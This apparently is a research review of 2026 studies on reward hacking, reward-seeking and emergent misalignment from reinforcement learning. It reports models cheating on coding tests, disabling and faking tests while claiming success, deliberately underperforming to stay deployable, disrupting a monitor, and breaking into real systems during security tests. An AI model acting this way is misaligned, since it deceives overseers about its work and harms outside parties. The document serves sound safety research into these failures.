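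In July 2026, a third team reported an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. They didn't mention the loopholes in documents or instructions, so the models had to find them. Both learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it cheated.

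On Anthropic's six tests, both models scored close to zero before and after training. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, both before and after training. The team then tried to provoke misalignment by adding an instruction, partway through training, that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that the model must never do it. Cheating fell and then recovered, the models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, and the misalignment scores still didn't change.

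### Why the results differ

The documents are an obvious possible cause. Before a model ever cheats, they might teach it to think of reward hacking as a single trait, and perhaps to associate that trait with bad characters. The AISI experiment provides some support for this, because the documents alone raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning.

But the documents can't be the whole explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect from documents alone, and they also got misalignment from instructions alone. Both the instructions and the documents, however, describe the cheats in advance. The third team's warning against cheating doesn't rule out an effect of this kind, because it came after the models had learned to cheat.

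The choice of model may matter as well. GPT-OSS and Kimi both became misaligned when the third team trained them to imitate insecure code, but they may still react to reinforcement learning differently from other models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models trained on some cheats tried new ones whether or not they were told to, while Qwen models used new ones more often only when told to cheat. One suggestion is that Claude has a more consistent persona than most models, so a change in one setting carries over to all the others. Another is that earlier safety training taught GPT-OSS and Kimi to separate cheating from malice.

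The variety of the cheats is a weaker explanation. The AISI team thought that a model with only three cheats to learn might memorise them, and that more variety might produce more misalignment. The third team used far more variety and found less misalignment. They wonder whether a narrow set of cheats encourages a model to see itself as a cheater, but they thought of this only after seeing the results. Their training may also have been too short or badly tuned.

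Other researchers say they tried to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking, failed, and did not publish the results. The published successes therefore probably make the effect look more common than it is. Anthropic's result shows that cheating can spoil a model's whole character, but the later attempts suggest that this happens only under particular conditions.

### Rewarding selfishness and rewarding good conduct

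Reinforcement learning can change a model's character even when the model doesn't cheat during training. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to earn as much as possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly on other measures, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say.

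This is close to the second history that Byrnes described, because the model won within the rules and still became more selfish elsewhere. The choice of opponent matters, though. With common textbook payoffs, defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 5 points a round instead of 3. Against someone who copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds and constant cooperation earns 30, so the same training method would favour cooperation.

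OpenAI tested the opposite kind of reward in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

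In a stricter version, the 5% came only from conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. Jagadeesh and colleagues saw no significant gain when they used the broader set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so the improvement depended on the reward and not just on the choice of conversations.

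This experiment bears on the dispute over whether character training can keep up with training on results. Behaviour improved when 5% of the training was character training and the other 95% continued as usual. But a score of 40% still means a lot of cheating, and the experiment was far shorter than the centuries of learning in Byrnes's sealed box.

### Cheating without a change of character

If the model is a simulator and its Assistant persona has improved, that would explain why good conduct in health conversations carries over to programming. The models that cheated constantly without becoming malicious are harder to explain.

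The models cheated mostly in software tasks like those used in training, and much less elsewhere. This makes it less likely that they were playing a persona, such as a programmer who takes shortcuts and means no harm, because a persona should show up in many settings.

They don't look much like consequentialist agents either. An agent that wanted a high score would search for ways to raise it in any scored task. In unfamiliar tasks, these models often tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. In one maze task, they exploited the scoring program on the few occasions when they came across it, but they rarely looked for it.

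The third team concluded that training had given the models a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. But in a task about getting more computing power than the rules allowed, GPT-OSS found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't expected, so the models had not simply memorised the tricks. The team also thinks that some of the failures to search came from limited ability, so a more capable model with the same training might search harder.

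## Learned habits or flexible pursuit of reward

A model that cheats may be repeating something that worked in training, or it may be working out what will score well now. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed telling these apart by checking whether the model changes its behavior when the context shows that the old behavior will no longer score well. If a user explains that there are no tests and that a colleague will judge the code by reading it, a model with a habit of opening the test file will still look for it, while a model pursuing reward will try to impress the colleague.

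By this test, verbal tics are habits. For example, some models keep telling the reader how honest they are being, and nostalgebraist suspects that judge models rewarded such phrases in training. When a user objects, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can agree that the phrases don't work on that user, explain why, and then use them again.

Overstated reports of success are harder to classify. Nostalgebraist calls them habits too, because they continue after the user has made clear that they are unwelcome. But the user's complaint shows only what the user wants. The model might still be trying to satisfy the kind of grader used in training, and a grader that rewarded confident summaries would reward them even if they annoyed the user.

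The clearest case of pursuit is when a model tries to cheat, sees why the attempt failed, and uses that to choose another approach. Still, the line between habit and pursuit may not be sharp. One reader replied to nostalgebraist that more varied training would make habits respond to more features of the situation, until they were hard to distinguish from pursuit.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

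A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking means adjusting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards, whether or not that involves hacking. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because obedient and reward-seeking models then act alike.

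Putting the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may take it for a test. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 that the grader and the user wanted different things, it took this for a test and wrote the code the user's way. So they trained models on about 4,600 invented memos, articles and papers for each set of beliefs. The documents described somebody's preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

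Teaching a model only the grader's preference would also give ambiguous results, because the model might infer that users want the same thing. In an early trial, a model taught to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

The solution was to train two copies of the same model on opposite conflicts. One copy learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, while another party D, such as the developer, prefers its opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers call the difference between them the grader gap:

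grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Suppose f is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and ¬f is an ordinary loop. If the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions uses them in 70% of its programs, and the other copy uses them in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that used comprehensions only out of habit would use them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed the developer's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap.

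Percentages understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the researchers also compared log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example, the gap in log-odds is 0.85 − (−0.41), about 1.25. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 percentage points but about 2.4 in log-odds, because the odds increase from 9:1 to 99:1.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about the comparison between grader and user.

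### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from early to late in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. If the later versions had only learned from the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

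The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points in the early version to 78 in the late one. A task about falsifying records showed the same pattern.

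The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the grader appeared to reward. These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was uncertain in some of the coding comparisons. Still, they are the strongest evidence so far that outcome-based training can produce something more flexible than a set of habits.

The model's written reasoning supports this. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the grader-gap study, examined the same o3 run in a March 2026 article published by OpenAI. They found that the model increasingly thought about how its work would be scored or monitored, even when the task didn't mention it. They call this metagaming. It became more common even on a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

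As far as the researchers could observe, successful cheating stayed very rare in the training tasks throughout this period. Attention to the grader apparently grew without much rewarded cheating, though some cheating may have gone unnoticed. This bears on Byrnes's question of whether o3 learned to cheat because cheating had earned rewards.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which the prompt includes a hint about what earns "reward". The late version of o3 from the capability run exploited the hint more often than the early version. The same increase appeared when the hint was labelled "score" or "grade", but not when it was labelled "cost" or "loss". A model with a fixed habit of following hints would follow them whatever the label. The released o3 exploited the hint less than the late version, so later training seems to have reduced the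 tendency.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of being graded, some of the model's habits of style and presentation became less common, and it earned less reward. A reader quotes these tests in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The result makes the habits less automatic than they look, but it doesn't make them flexible pursuit of reward, because the model did less of what graders like and did not look for another way to please them.

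### A responsive cheat that rarely searches

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The grader gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the three other parties, was 33 points in the original GPT-OSS 120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Because the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, the researchers concluded that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

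The cheating models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They appear to be the models from the experiment in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) that used reinforcement learning alone. Yudelson and Ivanov had seen only a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them.

The two conclusions are compatible because the tests required different things of the models. In the grader-gap test, the model already had a belief about what the grader would reward, and acting on it took no extra effort, since a comprehension is as easy to write as a loop. In Yudelson and Ivanov's tests, the models often had to discover how the scoring worked, and they rarely searched for long.

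GPT-OSS therefore seems to respond strongly to a grader's criteria when it knows them, but to make little effort to discover them. A ruthless agent would also need to persist in looking for them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a small penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged GPT-OSS from exploring.

### Graded tasks and ordinary work

METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. Nostalgebraist uses the same model almost every day and can't recall seeing it cheat. Much of his work with it is discussing software design, where there is no answer key to steal. If the model treated every conversation as an exam, it would look for one even there.

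He proposes that models pursue reward when a task looks graded and otherwise behave much as users want. A graded task typically has a clear goal, a definite way to score the result, and no person involved along the way. His own use of Claude models provides some informal evidence. When he gave them a score to raise, they exploited its flaws and neglected what he wanted it to measure. When he presented the same scoring criteria as a description of what he wanted and asked them to use their judgement, the results were much better.

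Schoen replied that the evidence increasingly contradicts this picture, and that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding too. He pointed to a report by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who finds current models lazy, prone to overstate their success and sometimes willing to cheat. Another programmer described leaving a model to work until several hundred tests passed. It reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests it considered impossible and written code to fake the results of ten more.

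Nostalgebraist accepts that such misbehaviour happens and that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. The remaining disagreement is about how common the misbehaviour is and whether it is a learned habit or flexible pursuit of reward.

The difference between Greenblatt's and nostalgebraist's experiences may have little to do with whether a task looks graded. Greenblatt often gives models long, very difficult tasks and lets them work unsupervised, whereas nostalgebraist's design discussions involve frequent human replies. Greenblatt has noticed that cheating becomes more likely as AI agents do more work on a task. With Claude Opus 4.6, laziness and overselling tended to appear after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Length, difficulty and lack of supervision could each explain the difference. Researchers could separate these factors from the appearance of grading by giving models the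 same long task with and without a visible score, and with and without a person checking in.

Records of ordinary use don't settle the question either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are low, but they cover only reasoning that the model wrote down. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled attempts, including some where the model never mentioned a grader.

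Nostalgebraist finds it remarkable that skill gained from reinforcement learning carries over to ordinary work while so much of the ruthlessness does not. Schoen suspects a less surprising explanation, which is that companies use judge models to score open-ended work such as software design. If so, they would have trained good behaviour there directly, with a grader that is harder to trick.

### A different failure for each training signal

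Byrnes developed a similar idea in August 2026. He argued that each kind of training signal tends to produce its own kind of misalignment:

| Training signal | Typical misalignment | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o's excessive praise of its users |
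| Automatic checks (RLVR) | Ruthlessly satisfying the letter of the test | The break-in at Hugging Face described below |
| Approval from a judge model (RLAIF) | Trickery where the judge is easy to fool | The overstated success that Greenblatt reports |

One model can show several of these. Byrnes expects a model trained on both automatic checks and judge models to infer from context which test it faces. It would then behave ruthlessly under automatic checks and present its work misleadingly to judge models. A judge model can interpret instructions roughly as intended, so it can reject a solution that satisfies only their letter. On a complicated task, however, the judge may miss incomplete work, which would explain why Greenblatt sees more problems on hard tasks.

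The categories are less distinct in practice. A reader pointed out that human graders often use the same kinds of criteria as judge models, so similar tricks would work on both. Byrnes agreed that the two could be grouped, and acknowledged that he relies on other people's reports of how models behave. His account fits the main examples, but he chose them to illustrate it. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with different graders and compare how they misbehave.

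### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. nostalgebraist's hypothesis predicts this behavior when a task looks graded, and Byrnes expects it from training on automatic checks. The models were also flexible, since they kept changing their approach until one worked.

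In the same month, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without permission during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August, AISI still couldn't tell how far the model had believed the situation was fictional. If it had attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, correcting that belief should have made attacks less common.

AISI replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately about attacking, it often recognised that doing so would be harmful.

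The result is evidence against the explanation that the model mistook reality for a game, unless the model didn't believe what the researchers told it. It isn't evidence against nostalgebraist's hypothesis, because a security test still looks like a graded task when its target is real. To test that hypothesis, researchers would need to keep the target the same and make the task look less like a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their character had improved.

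Anthropic investigated separate incidents involving its own models and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning Mythos 5 showed. Such reasoning has become less common across its released models, and the company tentatively attributes the decline to better environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training. If that is right, the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what developers reward.

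### Goals that outlast the task

Even a very flexible reward-seeker may care only about its score on the current task. As *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* points out, such a model has no reason to hide its misbehaviour in order to stay in use, because it doesn't care about future tasks. A model with lasting goals would have that reason, and it might also cooperate with other copies of itself.

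A model that aims for a high score for its own sake and one that aims to avoid retraining would both do what they predict the grader will reward, so the grader gap can't distinguish them. Outcome-based training doesn't directly reward lasting goals, but one could arise by accident. A model might develop a goal that usually goes along with a good score. If it later infers that high scores protect that goal from further training, it will keep scoring well to preserve the goal.

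In one test from OpenAI's work on o3, the model may have taken later consequences into account. It learns that a high score will prevent its deployment, so it can stay eligible only by doing badly on purpose. It did this in 1.7% of attempts at the end of the capability run and in 10.8% after the remaining training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment were at least part of its motive.

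But most of the increase came after the capability run, when the model also received other kinds of training. The instructions mentioned the threat to deployment, so the model didn't need to carry over a goal from earlier tasks. A simulator playing a character who wanted to stay in use might behave the same way.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a model pretended to share its developers' aims, which makes it another candidate. But Yudelson and Ivanov saw almost no such pretence when they used reinforcement learning alone.

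Neither result therefore establishes that outcome-based training gave a model a lasting goal. Stronger evidence would be a model that gives up reward in many unrelated tasks to pursue the same later goal, but did not do so before reinforcement learning.
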